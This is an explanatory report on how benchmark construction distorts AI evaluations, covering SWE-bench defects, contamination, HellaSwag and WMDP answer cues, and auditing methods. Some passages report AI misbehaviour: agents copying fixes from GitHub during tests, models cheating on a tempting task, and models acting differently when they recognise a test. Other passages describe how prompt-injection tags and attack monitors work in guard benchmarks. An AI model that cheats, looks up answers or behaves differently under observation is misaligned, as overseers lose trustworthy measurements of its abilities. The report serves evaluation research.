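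The team collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that named an issue they resolved (as in "fixes #24") and edited a file with a word like "test" in its path. This left 11,407 candidates. Software then installed each project as it was before the change and ran the tests without the fix and with it. The team dropped a candidate if anything failed to install or run, or if no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, about one in 41 of the original pull requests.

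| Project | Pull requests | Merged, with an issue and tests | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| scikit-learn | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| SymPy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| Astropy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 |
| pylint | 3,848 | 787 | 57 |
| Seven others | 35,821 | 3,658 | 677 |
| All 12 | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

These steps changed the mix of projects. Django, a tool for building websites, supplied 18% of the pull requests but 37% of the tasks. Astropy, an astronomy library, supplied 10% of the pull requests and 4% of the tasks.

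The rules also exclude some kinds of software work. Documentation and visual design rarely come with tests. Reorganising code usually doesn't change which tests pass, so no test goes from failing to passing. Some work never produces a merged change, such as reviewing a colleague's code or working out that a reported bug isn't one. New features are less likely to qualify because their tests often call functions that don't exist yet. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks whose first test run produced errors typical of missing names, since no one can guess what a programmer will call a new function.

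A model receives the issue text and the old code, but not the tests used to grade its solution. The solution has to pass the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. It also has to pass *regression tests*, which passed both before and after the fix and check that nothing else has broken.

### One fix as the standard for all fixes

Models can find solutions that differ from the original, which Jimenez and colleagues list as an advantage. But programmers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, as OpenAI notes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If a test checks a detail that the issue leaves open, such as the wording of an error message, a different but correct solution fails, which makes the task faulty.

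To try to remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Three developers judged each task, and a serious objection from any of them was enough to remove it. They objected to the description in 38.3% of cases and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, a share it describes as probably too high, and chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

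The review also left the benchmark with a smaller share of long tasks. The developers estimated that 22% of the 1,699 tasks would take more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, but Verified contains only 45. The published figures imply that about 12% of the long tasks and 37% of the shorter ones remained after the review, probably because larger changes involve more decisions that the issue doesn't mention. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known repositories.

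Even after a benchmark is released, evaluators can drop tasks that don't run. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how it would do on the missing 23. A difference of a point or two between scores on different subsets is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

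OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two tasks that remained in Verified in which a correct solution can fail.

The task pylint-4551 concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. Programmers can label a variable with the type of value it holds, such as text. The issue describes how the diagrams leave this information out and includes an example of the desired output. The original programmer solved the problem with a new function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. If a model puts the same code in a function called `read_type_hint`, it produces the right diagrams, but the test file stops with an import error before checking any of them.

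The task sympy-18199 concerns a function in an algebra library that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, where both sides must leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The task describes only this bug. However, the original pull request resolved three issues and also made the function work when p isn't a prime number. The tests cover all three issues, so a model that fixes only the described bug fails.

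SWE-bench's rules should have prevented both faults. The old pylint code has no `get_annotation` either, so the first test run should have produced the import error that led the team to remove other tasks. The pipeline was also supposed to combine the descriptions of every issue a pull request resolves, but the SymPy task includes only the last of the three. Three human reviewers then checked each task, and neither task was removed.

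### How many tasks are defective

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious defects in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the pylint example. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not specify, as in the SymPy example. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

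The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks because o3 failed them, and selecting by failure concentrates faulty items, as a difficulty filter does. The audit found about 82 defective tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Some tests for the 362 tasks outside the audit may also be too strict, and o3 may have passed them because it happened to make the choices they require.

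Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated the share of tasks in the whole benchmark whose tests would reject a reasonable, correct fix. Two language models judged this from each task's description and tests, and both models flagged the same 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. On tasks where earlier evidence had settled the question, both models flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those with sound tests. But these were clear cases, and the error rate on borderline tasks is unknown.

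Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed solutions, 61% of which now passed. But loosening a test also lets wrong solutions through. When they had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed. They therefore treat the resulting gains, of up to 12 points per system, as upper limits.

Some evidence also suggests that the problem is smaller. In a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, maintainers reviewed solutions to 27 Verified issues that had failed the tests, and found a valid solution for only one issue. With so few cases, the true share of such issues could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The maintainers also judged whether they would merge the code, so they could have rejected a working solution because it was badly written.

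### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Deng, Da and colleagues had tried to solve the mismatch by giving models more information (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Each task has a description of the problem and a list of requirements that people wrote with the tests in mind. For example, if a test checks for an exact error message, the requirements include that message. Where necessary, the task also gives the names of new functions.

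Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. But detailed requirements also make the task itself easier, so the drop doesn't measure how often tests reject valid solutions. The added details also change what the benchmark measures, since a model that receives them all no longer has to work out what the users need.

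In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code then inspected these, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both figures are shares of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for Verified, but they omit any defects among the 445 tasks that the filter passed. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation less than six months after making it.

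Some of the tasks judged broken can still be passed, because their tests are so incomplete that they accept an unfinished solution. This was the problem the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. The best model on Pro had by then scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Excluding the 249 tasks the engineers considered broken leaves only 482, so the model must have passed at least 105 of those 249. By the agents' count, it passed at least 56 broken tasks.

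Some of Pro's builders later repaired it in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), changing 391 tasks and discarding 89, which left 642. They usually added the missing detail to the description and left the tests alone. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task, then had to solve the task from the new description. In one task about listing the applications on a Mac, the tests expected the name "Sample", but models that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app". After they added an instruction to remove the ending, all five systems tested solved the task, which none had solved before.

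The 480 changed or discarded tasks are 66% of the original benchmark, but this figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 30% defect rate, because for 223 of them the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to stop the software from running thousands of unrelated tests. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired benchmark. So most of strong models' remaining failures on Pro came from the tasks and the grading, although the models had also improved in the meantime.

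OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. This would avoid relying on pull requests, but people also leave things out when they write tasks from scratch. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, a benchmark with prompts written this way. In 29 of its 113 tasks, the prompt left out something that the reference solution does but most otherwise successful models didn't. DeepSWE's tests didn't check for these details, so the omissions didn't lower the models' scores, but making the tests stricter would create the same mismatch between the prompts and the tests.

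### When remembering is the only way to pass

If nobody can solve a task from its description alone, models should score near zero on it. A model that passes anyway may have guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the surrounding code or seen the original fix in its training data. The last explanation is a realistic possibility for SWE-bench, because its fixes have been public for years.

In the task django-14725, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning mentions that Django introduced a setting of that name in about version 4.1. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. It then used another model to try to draw out memorised material from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced details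 of some tasks or fixes, and Gemini did so when given only a task's ID.

Contamination can help on sound tasks too, but a capable model may solve those without it. On defective tasks, contamination may determine whether a model passes. Suppose 30% of the tasks are defective. A model that solves 60% of the sound tasks and, having memorized nothing, none of the defective ones scores 0.7 × 60 = 42%. A weaker model that solves 45% of the sound tasks but passes 80% of the defective ones from memory scores 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 80 = 55.5%, which is 13.5 points higher.

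The effect on Verified is unknown, but it could matter because the 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by only 6 points in the six months before the audit. That doesn't prove that memory caused the rise. Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models for the unstated details with and without access to the code, which would help show whether models remember those details or infer them.

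Agents can also look up a fix during the test. On an early repaired version of Pro, one model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Dan and colleagues report that it solved only 237 of those tasks once they blocked access to the site. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied fixes from the history stored with each project. Version 2 removes that history and blocks the internet, but models can still use what they learned in training.

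### What tests accept and maintainers reject

Strict tests can make models look worse than they are, but code that passes tests isn't necessarily ready to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with readiness to merge on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes.

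Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't work properly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmers spent on the whole task. The sample is tiny, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR also notes that it chose tasks with many tests, which may be more clearly defined than ordinary programming work.

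A larger study followed, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), which is also the source of the finding about 27 issues. Four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified reviewed 296 solutions by five models and 47 of the original human fixes, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although their projects had merged every one, so METR expressed the models' results as a percentage of that human rate. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were still 24 points lower on average than their scores from the tests.

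Many of the rejections were about style or a project's conventions, which a model might have followed if asked. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise the code after a review. The gap is therefore weak evidence about what the models could do with feedback, but better evidence that a score of 60% doesn't mean "this model can resolve 60% of real issues".

### Why this matters for safety decisions

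The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for tracking whether its models are becoming capable of catastrophic harm. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of whether a model had reached the framework's "Medium" risk level for acting autonomously. It created Verified for this reason, because impossible tasks in a benchmark make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of Verified. Easier tasks explain part of that increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

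A score that is too low matters more in a safety evaluation than in a product comparison, because it can lead a company to release a model without the safeguards that its real abilities call for. If a policy required extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50%, the weaker model in the earlier example would need them with its score of 55.5%, but the stronger one, with 42%, would not. When OpenAI audited Pro, it warned that such flaws can misrepresent *safety cases*, the arguments a developer makes that a model is safe enough to deploy.

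Using several evaluations reduces the risk that one faulty benchmark decides the outcome. It helps less if the others also take their tasks and tests from public code, because they are likely to have the same faults.

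## Cues left by templates and model-written text

Benchmark builders who don't want to depend on public code or old exams can generate items with templates or language models. But the right and wrong answers in generated items often come from different processes. People may have written the right answers and a model the wrong ones, or one template may have produced every attack in a safety test. The model being tested can then score well by telling the processes apart, without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

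### Wrong endings from a language model

The best-known example is *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a test of common sense built from pairs of consecutive video captions. The task is to choose which of four endings completes the second caption. In one question, a woman sits down at a piano on stage. In the right ending, she sets her fingers on the keys. In a wrong one, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

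The right endings came from the original captions and the wrong ones from a small language model. To hide the difference, the team generated 1,023 wrong endings for each question and chose among them by *adversarial filtering*:

1. Split the questions at random into two parts.
2. Train classifiers on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the second part, replace generated endings that the classifiers easily detect with others that they rate as more realistic.
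4. Repeat with a new split until the classifiers' accuracy stops falling.

The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, common words and predictability. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Crowd workers then removed gibberish and any generated ending they preferred to the real one.

People answered 88% of a sample of questions correctly, while the best model scored 59%. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained because their filter targeted only style. Soon afterwards, BERT, a language model from Google, scored over 86%.

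To find out why, *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) trained and tested BERT on versions of SWAG with some of the information removed.

| What BERT receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words in random order | 60.4% |

BERT could pick out the real ending for most questions without the context or the word order. The team retrained BERT for each version, so the table shows how well the endings alone reveal the answer, not how much BERT relied on those cues when it also had the context.

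A better classifier wouldn't have fixed SWAG, because a filter can only choose from the endings the generator produces, and even the most convincing of those differed from human text. When the team repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on endings from SWAG's original generator settled at about 75%. With endings from GPT, a stronger language model, it fell below 30%.

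HellaSwag, the successor to SWAG, therefore used GPT to generate endings and BERT to filter them. It also added how-to articles from WikiHow. Longer generated endings were easier to tell from human-written ones, because each extra sentence could contain another detectable mistake. On the WikiHow questions, BERT's accuracy after filtering was about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two and 50% with three, and the team chose two-sentence endings.

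On the short video captions, the filter created faulty questions. People chose the real ending only 60% of the time, partly because some of the generated endings that fooled BERT were reasonable. Difficulty filters like this one keep questions that a model gets wrong, including those with a doubtful answer key. Human reviewers replaced the reasonable endings over several rounds, which raised human accuracy on these questions to 94%. The finished benchmark had 70,000 questions, on which people scored 95.6% and the largest BERT model scored 47.3%.

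### A later check of HellaSwag

Developers still use HellaSwag to compare models. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set for problems.

| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong endings that are implausible in any context | 85.1% |
| Grammar errors or typos in the wrong endings | 68.6% |
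| Grammar errors or typos in the question | 30.9% |
| Grammar errors or typos in the right ending | 24.1% |
| More than one right ending | 8.0% |
| Illogical "right" ending | 3.2% |
| A "wrong" ending that is better than the right one | 1.1% |

One wrong ending, for example, recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. Errors like this are cues because they are much more common in wrong endings than in right ones. The last three rows describe faulty items, which make up 8% to 12% of the set, depending on how much the rows overlap.

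Gemini agreed with two human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The grammar figures are less certain because a smaller model found errors in only 12% of the correct endings, half the share that Gemini found.

Chizhov and colleagues also tested ten models with and without the question text. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same when the question was missing, and all ten models answered 18% of the questions correctly without it. Contamination is unlikely to be the main explanation, because many of the unchanged answers were wrong, and a model that had memorised the answer key would have answered those questions correctly.

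The team's conclusion that the question plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases goes too far, because an answer also stays the same without the question when the question and the endings both point to it. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 62% from the endings alone, which is 37 points above guessing. Adding the question raised its score by another 22 points, to 84%.

The length of the endings also affected scores. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters chose the right ending 72% of the time when it was the longest and 59% of the time otherwise. Always choosing the longest ending would not help, because it is right in only 23% of the questions. The effect probably comes from the harness, which chooses the ending whose tokens are the most probable on average. Later words in a text are easier to predict, so this average favours long endings.

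### Hazardous knowledge in WMDP

In WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, the length of an option helps predict whether it is correct. The questions are meant to be harmless themselves but to indicate whether a model has more dangerous knowledge. The biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, and always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46%. One likely reason is that right answers often need qualifications to be strictly true, which makes them longer.

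That figure comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether a model stays ignorant of dangerous biology if developers remove text about it from the training data. Cues could hide the effect of removing that text, because an ignorant model might still use them to choose the right options.

O'Brien and colleagues gave three existing models the options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three answered 405 questions (31.8%) correctly. The team called these "shortcut" questions and the other 868 "robust", then tested their own models on both sets. The strong filter had removed more text from the training data than the weak one. A lower score means a model knows less about hazardous topics.

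| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Each model scored 5 to 10 points lower on the robust questions than on the full set, but the results still support the conclusion that filtering works. The strong filter removed 46% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on all questions and 47% on the robust ones. The order of the two filters reverses on the robust questions, but the gap between them is less than a point, which could easily be chance.

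The shortcut questions test more than test-taking skill. Removing biology texts from training lowered scores on these questions by 17 to 24 points, compared with about 9 on the robust ones. The removal should have made little difference if a model could solve the shortcut questions just by choosing the longest option. Choosing well among the options therefore seems to require some biology, much as the model in the recycling example might infer the question from the options. Dropping all 405 questions removes cues, but probably also some valid evidence of knowledge.

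O'Brien and colleagues took a different approach and kept the models from comparing options. They scored each option separately, using the probability the model assigned to it as an answer to the question. They had to leave out 197 questions that require a comparison, such as those with "all of the above". On the remaining 1,076, the models with filtered training data scored about as well as guessing. Some of their success on the robust questions may therefore have come from comparing options. But the format is also harder in general, so it could miss weak knowledge.

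Cues may also explain an odd result from the same project. The team had a language model rewrite biology papers with false information and trained some models on the rewritten papers, hoping to suppress the real knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text with biology vocabulary, even when its facts were wrong, made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions.

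### Limits on option length

Language models that write test questions can also tend to make the right option the longest. *MS-Exam-Gen* (Basit, Hanif and Shafique, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to write questions about brain and spine scans in multiple sclerosis. In an early set of difficult questions, the right option was the single longest 68.1% of the time.

The team replaced these questions and limited the length of the right option. In one group of new questions, it could be at most four words and 15% longer than the wrong ones. In another, the limits were two words and 8%, and the right option could not be the single longest. To measure the remaining cues, the team trained a simple classifier to find the right option from the form of the options alone. Its accuracy fell from 65.7% on the old questions to 36.4% on the new ones. The new questions also came from revised prompts, so the length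 limits may not explain the whole drop.

The right option was the single longest in only 6.6% of the new questions, compared with the roughly 25% expected by chance with four options. This creates a cue in the opposite direction. If every question had one longest option, a model could rule it out, guess among the other three and score about 31%. Similarly, deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no" from an inference dataset makes "no" a cue that the answer is not contradiction.

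Chizhov and colleagues recommend that, across the whole benchmark, the right answer be the longest option, the second longest and so on equally often. Limiting how much the options within each question differ in length is still useful, because it reduces the harness's bias toward long options.

Length limits and correct grammar don't remove every cue. Chizhov and colleagues tested the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on three other common-sense benchmarks with two options per question. Without the question, it scored 50% on WinoGrande, the same as guessing, but 77% on PIQA. It still scored 80% on 100 English items from Global PIQA that the benchmark's builders had corrected by hand. WinoGrande's options are single words, which leaves little room for differences in style, but few benchmarks can use such short answers.

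### One tag in every attack

Templates can leave even clearer cues than language models do. AgentDojo is a benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads during a task, such as an email. As they did for AgentHarm-Traj, Mou and colleagues split records from AgentDojo into steps to test guards. The resulting dataset, AgentDojo-Traj, has 1,220 steps, of which 352 are unsafe and 868 are safe.

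The attack template places the injected instructions between two tags that contain the word "INFORMATION". Demirkiran and Ernstberger found these tags in the history of all 352 unsafe steps and of 321 safe ones. A rule that flags every step with the tags therefore has perfect recall, a precision of 52% and an F1 of 0.687. Flagging every step in the dataset would give an F1 of 0.45. If the rule also requires the tool's name to start with one of 11 verbs, such as "send" or "delete", its F1 rises to 0.802.

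Tool names alone are even more revealing. Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table that gives each tool the label that most of its steps have. The table had an F1 of 0.901 on new interactions from the four domains it covered, such as banking, and 0.495 on a domain it hadn't covered.

Most of this fall happens because 83% of the steps in a new domain use tools that aren't in the table, and the table labels them all safe. The result shows that a guard can score high on mixed domains by memorising which tools attackers use in this dataset, without understanding attacks. It doesn't show that real guards fail in new domains.

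The tags are harder to judge because they are arguably legitimate evidence. They mark text that came from outside, and a guard should be more careful after an agent has read such text. But only the presence of outside instructions matters for safety. The tag's spelling is an arbitrary feature of the template, and other attacks may not have a tag. Since every unsafe step has one, the benchmark can't show whether a guard would detect an injection without it. A high score is evidence that a guard stops attacks in this format, but not that it stops prompt injection in general.

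Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74% of the safe steps with tags and 0.4% of those without. The two groups also differ in other ways, so to test whether guards rely on the tags themselves, Demirkiran and Ernstberger edited 64 steps with tags, half of them safe, and ran each version three times. The table shows how the share of blocked steps changed, in percentage points.

| Edit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
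|---|---|---|
| Rename the tags as "untrusted external content" | −8.3 | 0.0 |
| Replace tool names with meaningless codes | +11.5 | +1.0 |

Changing the formatting alone lowered Haiku's share by only 1.6 points. Haiku still blocked every unsafe step, so the edits affected only false alarms. The new tag warns more explicitly than the old one, so a guard that responded to its meaning should have blocked more steps, but Haiku blocked fewer. Haiku therefore seems to react partly to the template's wording. Not all guards use such cues. Luna hardly reacted, and a version of TS-Guard changed its decision on three of the 64 steps when the tags changed.

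Safe and unsafe records can differ even when no template produced them. LinuxArena tests monitors that watch agents working on computer systems. Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared 70 attacks crafted by people with 200 honest runs by Claude Opus. Average command length separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.905, so a random attack had shorter commands than a random honest run about 90% of the time. The separation was just as strong when all the runs came from Claude Haiku, so the difference between human and model authorship can't be the only cause. The monitor in LinuxArena also distinguished attacks from honest runs with similar command lengths, so it wasn't just measuring length.

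### Tests that models recognise

All the cues so far differ between items in the same benchmark. A feature that every item shares, such as a common template or obviously invented names, can also be a problem if it is missing from real use. Comparing the items won't expose such a feature. But if the safe response is correct in every item, a model that recognises the test can answer correctly just by always giving the safe response.

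Needham and colleagues (2025) found that models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that frontier models, when asked, can also distinguish records of tests from records of real use well above chance. But a model that answers correctly when asked may not have thought about tests during the original task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguish tests from real use in at least some layers.

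When Anthropic audited the behaviour of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, it looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. An investigator with access to the model's internal states reviewed each audit record, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the score was high in 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

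This matters because a recognised test may only measure how a model behaves under observation. Let T be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, U the same share in real use, and E the change in its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects one. If nothing else differs, then

rate in tests − rate in real use = (T − U) · E

A high T is therefore not enough to make a test misleading. The gap is zero if the model is just as suspicious in real use, or if suspicion doesn't change how the model behaves. The effect E is the least certain part of the argument, and researchers have tried to measure it by intervening.

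### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The largest effect comes from a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

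Suppose that E equals these differences (−27 points for Fable 5.2 and −4 for Fable 5.1), and that both models suspect a test in 90% of test runs and 10% of real tasks. Tests would then understate cheating by about 22 points for Fable 5.2 and about 3 for Fable 5.1. But peralice calls the result very tentative, and it concerns a single task. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in many of the runs without the extra line, in which case the experiment doesn't compare runs with suspicion to runs without it.

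*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises several other interventions, which have given mixed results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added thoughts about being in a test to a model's written reasoning, or removed them, and the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes in open-weight reasoning models and found small effects at most. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered models' awareness of tests and found that the effects differed between models in size and direction.

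Changing a model's written reasoning may be the wrong intervention, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Hua and colleagues (2025) instead changed the internal activations of a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, this made the model behave in a test as it did with real users. The result shows that recognising a test can control a model's behaviour, but not that it does so in models without such training.

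Recognizing an evaluation doesn't necessarily make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. In both settings, an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

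The evaluations may simply have been harder, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong one made them substantially worse. A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test therefore seem to affect its results more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. This might also explain the result for Fable 5.2, because peralice's extra line mentioned that the benchmark measures behaviour, which hints at the objective.

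If this is right, unclear items are part of the problem. An agent that meets an obstacle may think the scenario tests persistence when the builders meant to test whether it respects restrictions. Its failure is then partly a misunderstanding, and clarifying what the user wants may help more than making the scenario more realistic.

These interventions changed the instructions, the written reasoning or the model's internal activations, but not the templates or invented data in the items, so none of them shows which construction flaws reveal a test. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did change such features, but they measured how often guards blocked a step, not how often they suspected a test. A builder could run the same tasks with and without a suspicious feature and measure whether the model's suspicion and behaviour change. If only the suspicion changes, the feature reveals the test but doesn't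 distort the score.

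## How to audit a benchmark's construction

An auditor needs different material for each kind of construction artifact. To find exclusions, the auditor needs records of what the pipeline removed. Testing for cues requires only the released items. The search for faulty items is best started with a table of which models got which items right, because reviewers can use it to decide which items to read first.

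### Counting what each step removed

Builders can make exclusions visible by publishing how many items entered and left each step. Counts of suitable items are the most informative, because small losses compound. If each of five steps keeps 90% of the suitable items, 59% of them remain at the end (0.9⁵). If the same steps keep only 80% of one group, such as requests in slang, 33% of that group remains. The group has then shrunk by about 45% relative to the rest, although each step removed only 20% of it.

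Builders rarely know which items in the pool are suitable. They can label a few hundred by hand at the start, send them through the pipeline with the rest, and record which step, if any, removes each one.

If a builder publishes a rule instead of counts, an outsider can apply the rule to the source pool and compare the result with the release. Li wrote a tool for this called ScopeCard. The user supplies the released items, the population a claim is about, and a description of how the benchmark generates its test queries. ScopeCard matches the items with the population and stops if most don't match. Otherwise, it calculates the excluded share and searches for a simple rule that reproduces the release, such as a minimum number of interactions per user.

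A rule counts as "reproduced" if the items it selects have a Jaccard similarity of exactly 1 with the released items, and as "approximately reproduced" from 0.95. If a builder swapped a share ε of the items for others from the pool, the similarity is

(1 − ε) / (1 + ε)

Swapping 2% gives 0.96, which passes, and swapping 5% gives 0.90, which fails. Li's tests on artificial releases fit this calculation. With up to 2% of the units moved at random, at least 98.5% of the releases passed, and with 5% or more, none did.

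The stated rule for the recommendation benchmark Gowalla scored 0.9999, but the one for users in Amazon-Book scored only 0.33. All of the released Amazon-Book data satisfy the stated rule, but many users who also satisfy it are missing, so a further selection must have removed them. For the word senses in WN18RR, even the best simple rule scored only 0.595, and the actual rule remains unknown.

A high similarity confirms that the builders described their rule correctly, but the rule may still be a poor fit for what the benchmark is meant to measure. ScopeCard also can't reconstruct the decisions of a classifier or a human reader. If a benchmark uses a sample of wrong answers without explaining how the builders drew it, an answer may be missing only because it wasn't sampled. Li reports only internal user tests of the tool so far.

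### Sampling the rejected items

To learn how many rejected items were sound, someone has to read some of them. Suppose an auditor reads 100 random rejects and finds no false rejections. If the true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 3.0%

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. For other sample sizes, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of rejects in the sample.

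Even a 3% error rate among the rejects can mean a large loss when there are many of them. In the invented forum example, the classifier rejected 78,000 posts and passed 9,000 suitable ones. Three percent of the rejects is about 2,300 posts, so a clean sample of 100 is compatible with losing a fifth of all suitable posts (2,300 of 11,300). The classifier wrongly rejected 1,000 posts, or 1.3% of its rejects, and a sample of 100 would miss all of them more than a quarter of the time. To rule out a loss above 5%, the auditor would have to read about 490 rejects without finding a suitable post.

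To learn more from the same reading time, the auditor should sample the rejects of one step at a time, because a sample from everything the pipeline removed would consist mostly of duplicates and posts on other subjects. It also helps to draw more heavily from posts that the classifier only just rejected or that contain alarming words, and to correct for this when calculating the overall rate.

The auditor can also run two models on the false rejections to check whether excluding these items changes the models' ranking. If 10% of the population was removed, a 3-point lead reverses only if the leader trails by more than 27 points on the removed items. Suppose the two models score the same on the false rejections, and exactly one of them is right on 30% of these items. A sample of 20 false rejections then gives a margin of error of about 24 points, just enough to make a reversal unlikely, but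 finding 20 would take about 1,600 rejects in the forum example. If 60% was removed, the lead reverses if the leader trails by more than 2 points, and ruling that out takes about 2,900 false rejections. These are easy to find, since most of the population is among the rejects.

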